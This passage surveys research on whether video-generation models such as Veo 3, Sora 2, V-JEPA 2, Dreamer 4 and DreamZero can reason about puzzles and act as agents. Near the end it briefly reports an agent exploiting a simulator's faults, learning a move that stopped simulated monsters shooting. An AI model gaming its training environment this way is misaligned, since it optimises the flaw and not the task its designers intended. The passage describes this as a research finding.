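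Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and consider their scores a lower bound because a better prompt might raise them. Wording did make a large difference on the symmetry task, where Veo 3 had to complete a mirror image on a grid. The best and worst of ten prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and by 64 for random patterns. But an ability that depends so heavily on wording is less general than the best prompt makes it look. When a task has few possible answers, one success in twelve may also be luck.

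Veo 3's failures on the analogy task are harder to explain by poor prompts alone. The model saw one object change into another and had to change a third in the same way. It could do this for colour and size. For rotation and reflection, it scored below 33%, the rate for guessing among three options. Taking the most common answer from several clips made these results worse. The model usually rotated or reflected the object, but along the wrong axis.

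### Ten tries at a maze

Veo 3's best-known result is on mazes. Given ten tries at each 5×5 maze, it solved 78% of them, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%. To see what ten tries are worth, suppose that each try has the same chance p of success and that the tries are independent. Then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78

p = 1 − 0.22^(1/10) ≈ 0.14

A model that solves each maze about one time in seven would solve 78% of mazes within ten tries. The same calculation for Veo 2 gives a success rate of about 1.5% per try.

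But some mazes are harder than others, so the true average success rate for a single try is above 14%. If Veo 3 always solved 78% of the mazes and never solved the rest, extra tries would add nothing, and the single-try rate would also be 78%. The study's chart shows that extra tries did help, so the real rate is between 14% and 78%. The only single-try rate for a maze given in the study's text is 17%, for the mouse-and-cheese maze, which Veo 3 solved in 2 of 12 clips.

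Repeated tries work well when something can check the answers, as when a short program checks whether a path crosses a wall. They are less useful for a problem such as planning a route through an unfamiliar building, where nobody knows which of ten generated clips is right until somebody tries the route.

### The language model behind the prompt

Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before sending it to the video generator, so some of Veo's solutions may come from the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues say this is likely for the sudoku, and treat the rewriter and the generator as one system.

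As a check, the researchers gave pictures of the robot task, the mazes and the symmetry task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model at the time, and it could not reliably solve them. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have simply worked out the answers. It could still have helped by stating the task more clearly, and the symmetry results show how much that can matter. A language model can also plan some routes. When Gemini received mazes as text characters, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on 9×9 ones.

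He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, later tested, in effect, how much a perfect rewriter could help. They wrote prompts that described the solution to each task as explicitly as possible. These prompts improved some generators' scores, but only to a limited degree, because the models often failed to draw the solution they were given. The rewriter is therefore probably not the main reason for Veo's successes on tasks of this kind.

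Turning the rewriter off would not isolate what video teaches, however, because video generators also train on captions. V-JEPA initially trains without text, but at that stage it cannot take a written instruction to solve a maze. No experiment like those Wiedemer and colleagues ran on Veo has tested the claim that video alone is sufficient.

### Tests on other puzzles and newer generators

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon assessed Veo 3 less favourably in an independent study, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* They tested the model on twelve kinds of reasoning, from geometry and counting to reading charts and medical images, and turned the tasks into a benchmark called MME-CoF. They generated six clips for each case and judged whether each clip showed a correct and stable process.

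Veo 3 could follow a path with few branches and pick out an object that was large and distinct from its surroundings. On longer, branching routes, it took wrong turns and showed no consistent plan. When it had to fold or assemble a three-dimensional shape, it often produced misaligned or self-intersecting structures. Guo and colleagues conclude that current video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but could be useful alongside a dedicated reasoning model. Their detailed analysis used a handful of examples per category, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes Veo makes than of how often it makes them.

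Sora 2's maze results raise a more specific doubt about generality. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that it solved 20 of 50 square mazes but none of the 50 hexagonal or 50 circular ones. A person who understands that a path must not cross a wall can apply the idea to a maze of any shape. The scoring was strict, since one red pixel on a wall counted as failure, and curved corridors may be harder to draw accurately. But failing every hexagonal and circular maze also fits Kang's results with simulated balls, where generators did well near their training examples and badly beyond them.

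VGI-Bench is the broadest test of newer generators. It has 810 problems in 27 tasks, among them untying a knot, the Tower of Hanoi and fitting tiles into a frame, mostly in realistic settings because generators learn mainly from realistic footage. A clip has to reach the goal by legitimate steps. Its score is

score = completeness × average of 1 / (x + 1)

where completeness measures progress towards the goal, x is the number of times the clip breaks a given rule, and the average covers all the rules for that task. A clip that finishes the task but breaks one of two rules once scores 1 × (½ + 1)/2 = 75%. A clip in which nothing happens breaks no rules but scores close to zero, since it makes little progress.

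ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest, with 51.0 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 44.4 and Kling 3.0 with 44.0. Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Puzzles with explicit rules were difficult for most models. Veo 3.1's score on these fell from 31.8 at the easiest level to 13.5 at the hardest. MiniMax H3 was an exception, scoring 47.6 on the hardest puzzles, higher than its overall score.

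These numbers are not percentages of problems solved, and they depend partly on how He and colleagues chose the tasks. They accepted a task only if at least one leading generator could solve a sample of it and at least one could not. Excluding tasks that every model or no model could solve partly explains the middling top score. The automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with human preferences between pairs of clips only 73% of the time. The benchmark is more informative about how the models fail. In one clip, a second car appeared halfway through a maze, and in another, a cup stayed in place on a laptop lid as the lid tilted.

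### Whether frames work like thoughts

Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo's puzzle-solving to chain-of-thought, in which a language model solves harder problems by first writing out intermediate steps. A video of a circle moving through a maze also shows intermediate steps, so they call this *chain-of-frames*. If the analogy is right, generating video is a way of reasoning through space and time, and longer videos might let a model solve problems with more steps.

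One result in their own study counts against this. Nano Banana, an image generator that draws the whole route in a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, so generating the steps in between gave no visible advantage there. On irregular mazes, Nano Banana failed completely, while Veo 3 had some success.

The analogy also doesn't fit how diffusion generators work. A language model can read its first step before it writes the second. A diffusion generator removes noise from the whole clip at once, so the order of the frames is not the order in which it works out the solution. If it reasons step by step, it would probably do so across the denoising steps.

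He and colleagues decoded half-finished clips from four open generators at several points during denoising and recorded whether the visible solution had changed since the previous point. It changed from wrong to right in fewer than 1% of cases at every stage. Changes from one wrong answer to another were far more common, at about 25% between the tenth and twentieth steps. In the second half of the process, 91% of the solutions did not change. They note that *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), a study of two open generators on more than 480 mazes, also found that models settle on a solution early.

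So these models seem to settle on a route early and spend most of the remaining steps drawing it. Chain-of-thought is useful largely because it lets a language model go back and correct mistakes, which these generators hardly ever did. Settling early also helps explain why extra tries are useful, since each one starts with a new first guess. *Video Models Reason Early* cites earlier work in which sampling more clips improved reliability on mazes by 10–20%. The evidence on denoising comes only from open generators, which are mostly weaker, and the best commercial ones may behave differently.

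### Learning new puzzles quickly

The tests so far measure what a generator can do from a prompt. Chollet's definition of intelligence requires measuring how quickly a model learns something new, and video training has produced its best result on this kind of test.

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) compared a video generator, CogVideoX1.5, with a language model of about the same size, Qwen3-4B, on ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers turned each pair into a short video in which the first grid suddenly becomes the second, and gave the language model the same grids as text. They trained a small set of extra weights in each model and left the original weights unchanged.

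With two attempts at each puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. The video model also needed fewer examples to learn sudoku, the number puzzle Hitori and Connect 4, and in route-finding it sometimes needed only a tenth as many. It did worse than the language model at chess, probably because the language model's training text included so much about the game. The two were about equal at predicting simple one-dimensional patterns.

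This is evidence that video training prepares a model for problems that look nothing like ordinary footage. *From Generation to Generalization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, notes that the generator had never trained on anything resembling ARC-AGI, yet produced sensible grids even when it got the answer wrong. The paper also describes the method as far from the state of the art.

But every task in the comparison used a grid. The video model received each grid as an image, whereas the language model had to reconstruct the rows and columns from a string of numbers. The results therefore show an advantage in spatial puzzles, but they don't show whether it extends to problems that aren't naturally visual, such as deciding whether an argument is valid. The language model was also very small. On single attempts, the video model scored 12.5%, while two much larger language models from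 2024 scored 21% with no extra training.

VGI-Bench tested three open video generators that other researchers had trained on a million artificial examples of abstract puzzles. The training raised Wan2.2's overall score from 21.5 to 41.2. It gained 40.5 points on tasks with the same structure as the training puzzles, 17.1 on tasks with a partly similar structure, and 6.2 on the rest. On tasks that depend on the order of events, it lost 11 points. Another model got slightly worse on tasks that did not resemble its training. Even with a million examples, the models mostly improved at the kinds of puzzles they had practised.

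### Giving a language model pictures of the future

A video model and a language model might do better together if the first is good at showing what will happen and the second at working out what follows from it. The experiments support this for some problems and show why it fails for others.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, trained BAGEL, a model that produces both text and images, to solve problems either in words alone or by generating still images between its written steps. The images helped on tasks that require imagining how a scene changes or how it looks from another angle. These tasks included predicting where the holes will be in a punched sheet of paper once it is unfolded, which hole a bouncing ball will enter, and what the unseen side of a stack of cubes looks like. For paper folding, reasoning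 with images matched reasoning in words after less than a quarter as many training examples. When the model described the unseen side of the cubes in text, it almost never got the shape right, but more than half of its images were accurate.

The pictures gave no clear benefit on mazes or Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes. Wu and colleagues explain this with a limit on how much a picture can reduce uncertainty about the next step of reasoning. Slightly simplified, it is

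benefit ≤ the smaller of I(picture; state) and I(next step; state)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. A picture is useful only so far as it reveals the state of the problem *and* the next step depends on that state. In a 5×5 maze, the solver's position is one of 25 squares, which takes log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits to specify. A language model can easily keep track of that without drawing anything. When the researchers trained small networks to read the position from BAGEL's internal activity, they succeeded almost perfectly after fine-tuning, even though the model's written reasoning never gave the coordinates. Mazes are the most popular test of reasoning in video models, but they are among the problems where pictures add least.

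An inaccurate video prediction can also mislead a model. *World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in a puzzle or a real scene, and let it request a video predicting the outcome. The model often did not request one, even when a video would have helped. When the researchers made it watch a video for every question, its accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell, because it relied on clips that were plausible but wrong.

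Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide when to request a clip and whether to trust it. It initially scored 33.2% on the puzzle questions, where guessing would give 25%. Training on worked examples, some of which used the video generator, raised its score to 61.8%, and further training in those two decisions raised it to 72.3%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the first round of training. The final system requested a clip for 42.5% of questions. Making it request one every time reduced its score to 68.6%, and removing its ability to reject bad clips reduced it to 65.3%.

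Better video would not be enough, because models also have to use their predictions well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine multimodal language models on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in. Before acting, a model could try any move in an exact simulator of the environment, which amounts to a perfect world model. Most models did worse on average with this option, though the GPT-5 family did not. Some used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. The models struggled to choose what to simulate and to act on the result. They had not been trained to use the simulator, though, and Zhou's results suggest that training would help.

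These experiments favour using a language model for most of the generality and a visual model for specialised tasks. That is promising for robotics, but it does not support the view that video prediction by itself leads to general intelligence.

### The case that video is necessary

In 2023 LeCun called language models "an off-ramp" on the highway towards human-level AI. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers them "not a viable path". Besides his argument about the volume of visual data, he holds that a system cannot plan unless it can predict the consequences of its actions.

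Fei-Fei Li comes to a similar conclusion from the study of vision. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she describes language models as "wordsmiths in the dark; eloquent but inexperienced, knowledgeable but ungrounded". She thinks they lack spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, which she regards as a foundation of human thought.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position in between. He has said that language models learned more about the world than he expected, but that much about space and movement is hard to put into words. He also disagrees with LeCun's claim that human intelligence is too specialised to count as general. In December 2025 he replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", meaning that a brain can be general without being good at every conceivable problem.

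Mitchell's position supports video training less than it may seem to. The last of the four fallacies she identifies is that "intelligence is all in the brain", and she draws on research suggesting that human thought depends on having a body. A model that passively watches video still has no body. If she is right, models would need to act in the world, and training on more video would not substitute for that.

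### What language models achieved without predicting video

In 2026, systems built around language made rapid progress on two tests that had seemed to show them stuck on unfamiliar problems. The claim that general intelligence requires training on video implies that such systems should get stuck on those problems.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

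FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models built around language cannot handle new or abstract problems. But GPT-6 Astra is multimodal, and we can't tell from its scores how much each kind of data contributed. To find out, researchers would need to compare two models that differed only in whether their training included images and video. Still, neither test requires much knowledge of how the physical world moves, so it would be surprising if learning to predict video had been decisive for the model's performance in research mathematics.

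Progress has been uneven. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested each of three multimodal models on 50 mazes that it had to navigate step by step. Claude solved four, and Kimi and Qwen solved one each. No model solved a maze with a switch and gate or a distracting object, and half of all attempts never got within 47 moves of the goal. Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in January 2026. The best of the leading models they tested answered only 27% of the paper-folding questions correctly.

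A model can evidently learn to play simple interactive games without being a video generator, since GPT-6 Astra does well on ARC-AGI-3, which also consists of such games. The large difference between Astra's two scores shows that results also depend heavily on the software around a model, particularly how it keeps track of what the model has already tried. Poor tracking may explain some failures in long mazes better than a lack of video training does. Paper folding is a more convincing case for visual training, since generated pictures improved BAGEL's results on that task.

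Some definitions of general intelligence, such as Spiegel's, also include physical skills like car repair. Even under these definitions, video would not be strictly necessary, because a robot could learn those skills by practising. However, existing video is far cheaper than millions of hours of robot practice.

### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys have asked experts about the limits of current methods, but not specifically about video. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That fits LeCun's view of language models, but also the view that AI needs better memory or some method nobody has thought of. The survey came before the results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4.

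The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute has since said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet that standard without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt, so even an accurate forecast would leave the argument about video largely unsettled.

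## Agency: how a predictor becomes an actor

Agency means selecting actions because of their predicted effect on a goal. Video models can be connected with agency in three ways, which people often confuse when arguing about these models. A video generator can *depict* an agent, such as a woman searching a room for her keys. A predictor can be *part of* an agent if another program uses it to predict the result of each possible action and then picks an action. A whole system can *be* an agent if its actions depend on such predictions.

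We can tell an agent from a good imitation of one by changing the consequences of an action and seeing whether the choice changes. Suppose every driver in a model's training clips takes a certain bridge to the hospital, but a flood has since weakened the bridge. A model that only continues the pattern will drive onto it, while an agent that can predict that the bridge will collapse will take another road, even though no driver in the clips did.

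*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that recent systems have blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating interactions with it and generating actions.

### The argument that Sora is an agent

Soon after OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, Caleb Biddulph argued in *OpenAI's Sora is an agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Sora could play any video game without changes to the model. Sora only produces video, so he proposed putting the controls in the video.

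1. Record one second of Minecraft and add a drawing of a keyboard and mouse below it, with keys that turn black when the player presses them.
2. Pause the game and have Sora continue the clip for a tenth of a second.
3. Check the colour of each key in the last generated frame. The black ones are the keys that the player in Sora's clip is pressing.
4. Hold down the same keys in the real game for a tenth of a second, add the real footage to the clip, and start again from step 2.

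A prompt such as "building a house" would steer the player. Biddulph also suggested generating a full minute of house-building each time and using only the first tenth of a second, or generating several clips and taking the most common key presses. One could also give Sora a picture of the end of a Super Mario level and have it generate the gameplay leading up to it. He expected the same approach to work for drones, robot arms and office computers.

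This was a sketch, since the public could not yet use Sora. Biddulph first called the model "agent-complete" in his title, but changed it after readers objected that the term implies competence at nearly every task that requires agency. He said the most correct title might be "OpenAI’s Sora can be transformed into an agent without additional training", which means that Sora could be part of an agent.

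Other readers doubted that such an agent would be much good. One pointed out that watching people ski doesn't teach anyone to ski, and that someone who can see every key press in a record-breaking game may still be unable to reproduce it. Another asked whether a system is an agent if somebody has to give it a task, and someone replied that people didn't choose hunger or pain either.

The most serious objection concerned imitation. On this view, an agent considers possible actions and picks one for its expected consequences, and there is no particular reason to think that a model trained only to predict video has learned to do that. Biddulph's Super Mario example shows why the difference matters. Suppose there are two ways to reach the flag at the end of a level, a long jump that works one time in five and a staircase that always works. Of 100 recorded players, 90 jump and 10 take the stairs,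 so 18 jumpers and 10 stair-climbers reach the flag. Now ask a generator that has learned these recordings perfectly to fill in the play between the start and the flag. It will show a jump in

18 / (18 + 10) ≈ 64%

of its clips. Biddulph's method takes the most common action, so it would jump, and it would fail four times out of five. An agent that compared the consequences would take the stairs.

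Biddulph's method extracts what a video predictor has learned about how people act. A system needs an action-conditioned model to choose well where people choose badly.

### Planning with predicted outcomes

A planner proposes several sequences of actions, has an action-conditioned predictor work out where each would lead, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

a* = the sequence a₁, …, a_T that minimises | P(z, a₁, …, a_T) − z_g |

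Here z describes the present situation, P gives the predicted situation after the T actions, and z_g describes the goal.

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 20 centimetres along a table whose edge is 30 centimetres away. We can describe the cup by its distance along the table and its height above the tabletop, both in centimetres, so the goal is (20, 0). The planner considers three pushes.

| Push | Predicted result | Distance from goal |
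|---|---|---|
| Gentle | (8, 0) | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| Medium | (17, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Hard | (35, −75) | 15 + 75 = 90 |

It picks the medium push. Afterwards the robot takes a new picture and plans again to cover the last few centimetres.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real robot arms, using about 360,000 numbers per frame instead of the example's two. The model had already trained on more than a million hours of internet video, but nothing in that video linked a command to a robot's movement. The researchers therefore kept its encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening from one frame to the next. The recordings included failed attempts, and the predictor received no information about the task or whether the arm succeeded.

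The planner starts with random actions, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to a picture of the goal, and samples new actions around them. It does this for ten rounds of 800 candidate actions, making 8,000 predictions before each movement of at most about 13 centimetres. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

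| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Strangely, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, and the two tasks used different goal pictures, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the advantage over Octo is large enough to take seriously.

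However, the researchers did some of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and then in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way "left" is for the arm.

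The same study offers some support for LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. The researchers also adapted a version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to the same robot data and used it to plan the robot's movements. Choosing each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task using Cosmos. The researchers tested only a tenth as many candidate movements per round with Cosmos, so the success rates are not a fair comparison of how well the two models predict. But even with the smaller search, one attempt at moving a cup would have taken over an hour.

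### How errors compound

Both of these planners looked just one action ahead. Looking further ahead is difficult because a planner has to feed each prediction into the next. If each step is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. For a model with 98% accuracy per step and a 50-step plan, this gives

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the whole prediction is right only about 36% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time (0.9^(1/50)).

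The number of possible plans also grows with their length. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans, and a planner can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The V-JEPA 2 experiments got around both problems by using intermediate pictures to divide a long task into short ones.

The calculation overstates the problem for a robot that looks at the world again after every movement. Each new picture replaces the predicted state with the real one, so prediction errors stop accumulating. But a new picture can't undo damage, such as a broken cup. It also doesn't help with a choice whose consequences appear only much later, such as whether to turn left or right at the start of a long route. For that, the planner still has to predict a long way ahead or rely on having learned which first steps tend to work out.

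### Labelling the actions in recorded video

Another way to get from video to action is to infer what the people in the video did and train a policy to imitate them. Unlike the first Genie, which learned its own action codes, an *inverse dynamics model* identifies real actions, such as key presses. It learns to do this from a smaller set of recordings in which the actions are known.

OpenAI used this method for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). The company first paid people to play while it recorded their keys and mouse movements. It then trained an inverse dynamics model to estimate

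p(aₜ | x₁, …, x_T)

the probability of each action at time t, given the whole clip. This is much easier than deciding what to do, because the model also sees what happened next. If the character is in the air a moment later, the player probably pressed the jump key. The developers ran this model on gameplay videos from the web and obtained a label for every frame. Finally they trained a policy to predict the player's action from the earlier frames alone:

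p(aₜ | x₁, …, xₜ)

According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), about 2,000 hours of recorded play were enough to label 70,000 hours of video. The resulting policy behaved like a typical player with no particular aim, so OpenAI trained it further on selected footage and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the better of VPT's two imitation policies made sticks, an early step towards tools, in 53% of hour-long Minecraft games, but normally got no further. VPT reached diamonds, a common goal for Minecraft agents, only when it also learned by trial and error in the live game.

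The method suits any activity that people record on a screen. OpenAI's patent application for the VPT work lists mouse clicks, key presses and touchscreen input among the possible actions. Researchers have since applied the same idea to tutorial videos of ordinary computer programs to train agents that operate a computer. The cursor's movements are easy to follow in these videos, but a keyboard shortcut is visible only through its effect.

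A policy trained on labelled video learns what people did, including their mistakes. In the Super Mario example, it would jump about nine times out of ten. It could therefore be very competent at ordinary tasks but have only a limited form of agency, choosing actions mostly by precedent.

### Practising inside the model

A policy can improve on its human examples by practising inside a world model. Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 this way in three stages, again to play Minecraft.

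1. A world model learns to predict the game from 2,541 hours of human play, with the players' keys and mouse movements as inputs.
2. The researchers add a policy, which learns to copy the players' actions on a given task, and a reward predictor, which learns to recognise when the task is complete.
3. The policy and the world model take turns. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the reward predictor scores it. Training makes an action more likely if it led to better results than expected, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour of the human players.

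The policy does not play the real game until it is tested. In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games, or about seven. A policy built on Gemma 3, a multimodal language model, and trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and never found a diamond.

An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get one diamond, so Dreamer 4's seven diamonds in a thousand games is a better result than it may sound. If every action had to be right, a player who was 99.99% accurate per action would succeed only about 9% of the time (0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰). Long tasks like this are possible mainly because a player can undo most mistakes. The researchers also gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of tasks leading up to the diamond, so it did not have to work out the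 overall plan.

An earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds without any human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond at some point, but only by practising in the live game across 100 million steps. A half-trained robot could do a lot of damage in that many steps, so practising inside a model is attractive.

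Dreamer 4 also provides the clearest evidence on how much action data a world model needs. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all 2,541 hours of video but withheld most of the recorded actions. They scored how closely each version's predictions matched the real frames, with 0% meaning no better than training without actions and 100% meaning as good as training with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%.

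In a further test, the model was given actions only for video of the game's ordinary landscape, while its video of two other regions, which look completely different, was unlabelled. In those regions it still achieved 76% and 80%. This supports the idea that a model can learn mostly from passive video and needs only a modest amount of action data to make use of it. But the test measured prediction, all the video came from one game with one set of controls, and the agent that found diamonds had the full set of actions.

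A policy trained inside a world model is limited by how well the model predicts the results of unusual actions. To test these predictions, Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside several Minecraft world models. The person completed 14 tasks in the Dreamer 4 model and five in Oasis, the next best. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon filled in a large structure that the player had not built. People who place a few blocks usually go on to place more, so Oasis was apparently predicting what players do next as well as how the game responds.

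In a training environment, that mistake would teach a policy that walls get built whatever it does. To avoid such optimistic predictions, Dreamer 4 does not give its world model information about the policy's current task. If the world model received the task of collecting diamonds as input, it might predict diamonds regardless of the player's actions.

A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's faults. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber found that their VizDoom agent sometimes learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but the trick failed in the real game. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play presumably reduces this problem but also makes the policy less inventive.

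*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a similar process that uses a separate model for each role. Genie 3 generates city scenes, the agent SIMA 2 attempts tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and a model based on Gemini scores the attempts. SIMA 2 then trains on its own experience, with no new recordings of human play. Its scores rose on nearly all of the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. A generated world can therefore be good enough to learn in, but these results don't show that the skills would carry over to a real street, where the physics differs from Genie's and nobody has a reliable way to score success automatically.

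### Training a video generator to move a robot

In the approaches described so far, the policy or planner is an addition to the predictor. Developers can also train a video generator to output a robot's movements directly. Nvidia researchers call the result a *world action model*. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started with Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters, and trained it to produce short stretches of future video together with the motor commands that go with them. Leaving out the robot's readings of its own joints, the model, called DreamZero, learns

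p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | video, past)

The first factor on the right is ordinary video generation. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which works out the movements that would produce the video. DreamZero therefore does roughly what Biddulph proposed for Sora, except that it outputs motor commands instead of a picture of a keyboard. It also needed additional training on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control in homes, shops, offices and other places.

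DreamZero generates movement in stretches of 1.6 seconds. After the robot has carried out each stretch, real camera frames replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so errors in the video don't build up. Speed was a bigger obstacle, because the model at first took 5.7 seconds to generate each stretch. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds by using two very expensive chips and a version of the model that removes the noise in a single step.

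The researchers compared DreamZero with *vision-language-action models*, which are multimodal language models trained to output robot movements. This is one of the few direct comparisons of video and language as starting points for action. On familiar tasks with new objects in new places, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the steps on average, while the best vision-language-action model completed 27.4%. On ten tasks missing from DreamZero's robot data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

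Completing some of the steps is much easier than finishing the task. On a second robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only nine of 40 attempts (22.5%). Its two rivals finished five and three. The result favours video, but the numbers are small, and Ye and colleagues ran the comparison themselves.

Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video it generated. The robot usually did what the video showed, even when that was a poor way of doing the task. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video generators would make better robots, and a comparison of two model sizes supports this. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 50% progress on simple tasks, while the 5-billion-parameter version averaged 21%. However, more realistic video may not be enough, since it can still be physically inaccurate.

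The researchers also filmed people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks and added 12 minutes of this video, without any record of actions. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. If this held up at scale, robots could learn new skills from the enormous supply of video of people. But the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the 16-point difference could easily be chance. The added clips also showed exactly the tasks in the test.

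*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from Nvidia and Stanford, uses a smaller generator with 2 billion parameters and much less robot data. It learned from 50 demonstrations per task in simulation and 15 to 80 per task on a real two-armed robot. It succeeded in 98.5% of trials on one simulated benchmark and 67.1% on another. In four real tasks, including folding shirts and putting sweets in a resealable bag, it averaged 93.6 out of 100 for completion.

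The researchers also trained the same network without the earlier video training to measure how much of this performance came from video. Its success rate on the easier simulated benchmark was only 3.9 points lower. On shirt folding with the real robot, it scored 80.8, compared with 99.5 with video training, and its movements were so jerky that the researchers stopped testing it for fear of damaging the robot. Video training therefore improved performance, but the network could learn much of what it needed from robot demonstrations alone.

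Cosmos Policy can work in two ways, one with more agency than the other. Normally it outputs the movement a human operator would probably have made, as DreamZero always does. But it can also generate several possible movements, predict the scene that would follow each one, estimate the chance of success from there, and choose the best. This raised its average score by 12.5 points on the two hardest real tasks, but choosing each two-second movement took about five seconds.

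Planning worked only after the researchers trained the model on 648 more recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including failed attempts. The original model had learned from people's demonstrations, which nearly always succeeded, so it could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag. A model learns to predict mistakes from data that contains them, which in practice limits what polished instructional videos can teach a planner.

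### Why capable agents need a world model

All of these methods start with a predictor and build something that acts. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, anything that acts capably enough must contain a predictor.

The theorem is about a policy that receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The policy counts as competent if its chance of achieving each of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can always see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other.

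Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ of it just by giving the policy different goals and watching what it does. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If an agent does at least 80% as well as possible on goals with 51 sub-goals, its choices reveal, to within about 0.11, the probability of an event that happens half the time. With 5,001 sub-goals, the margin shrinks to about 0.011.

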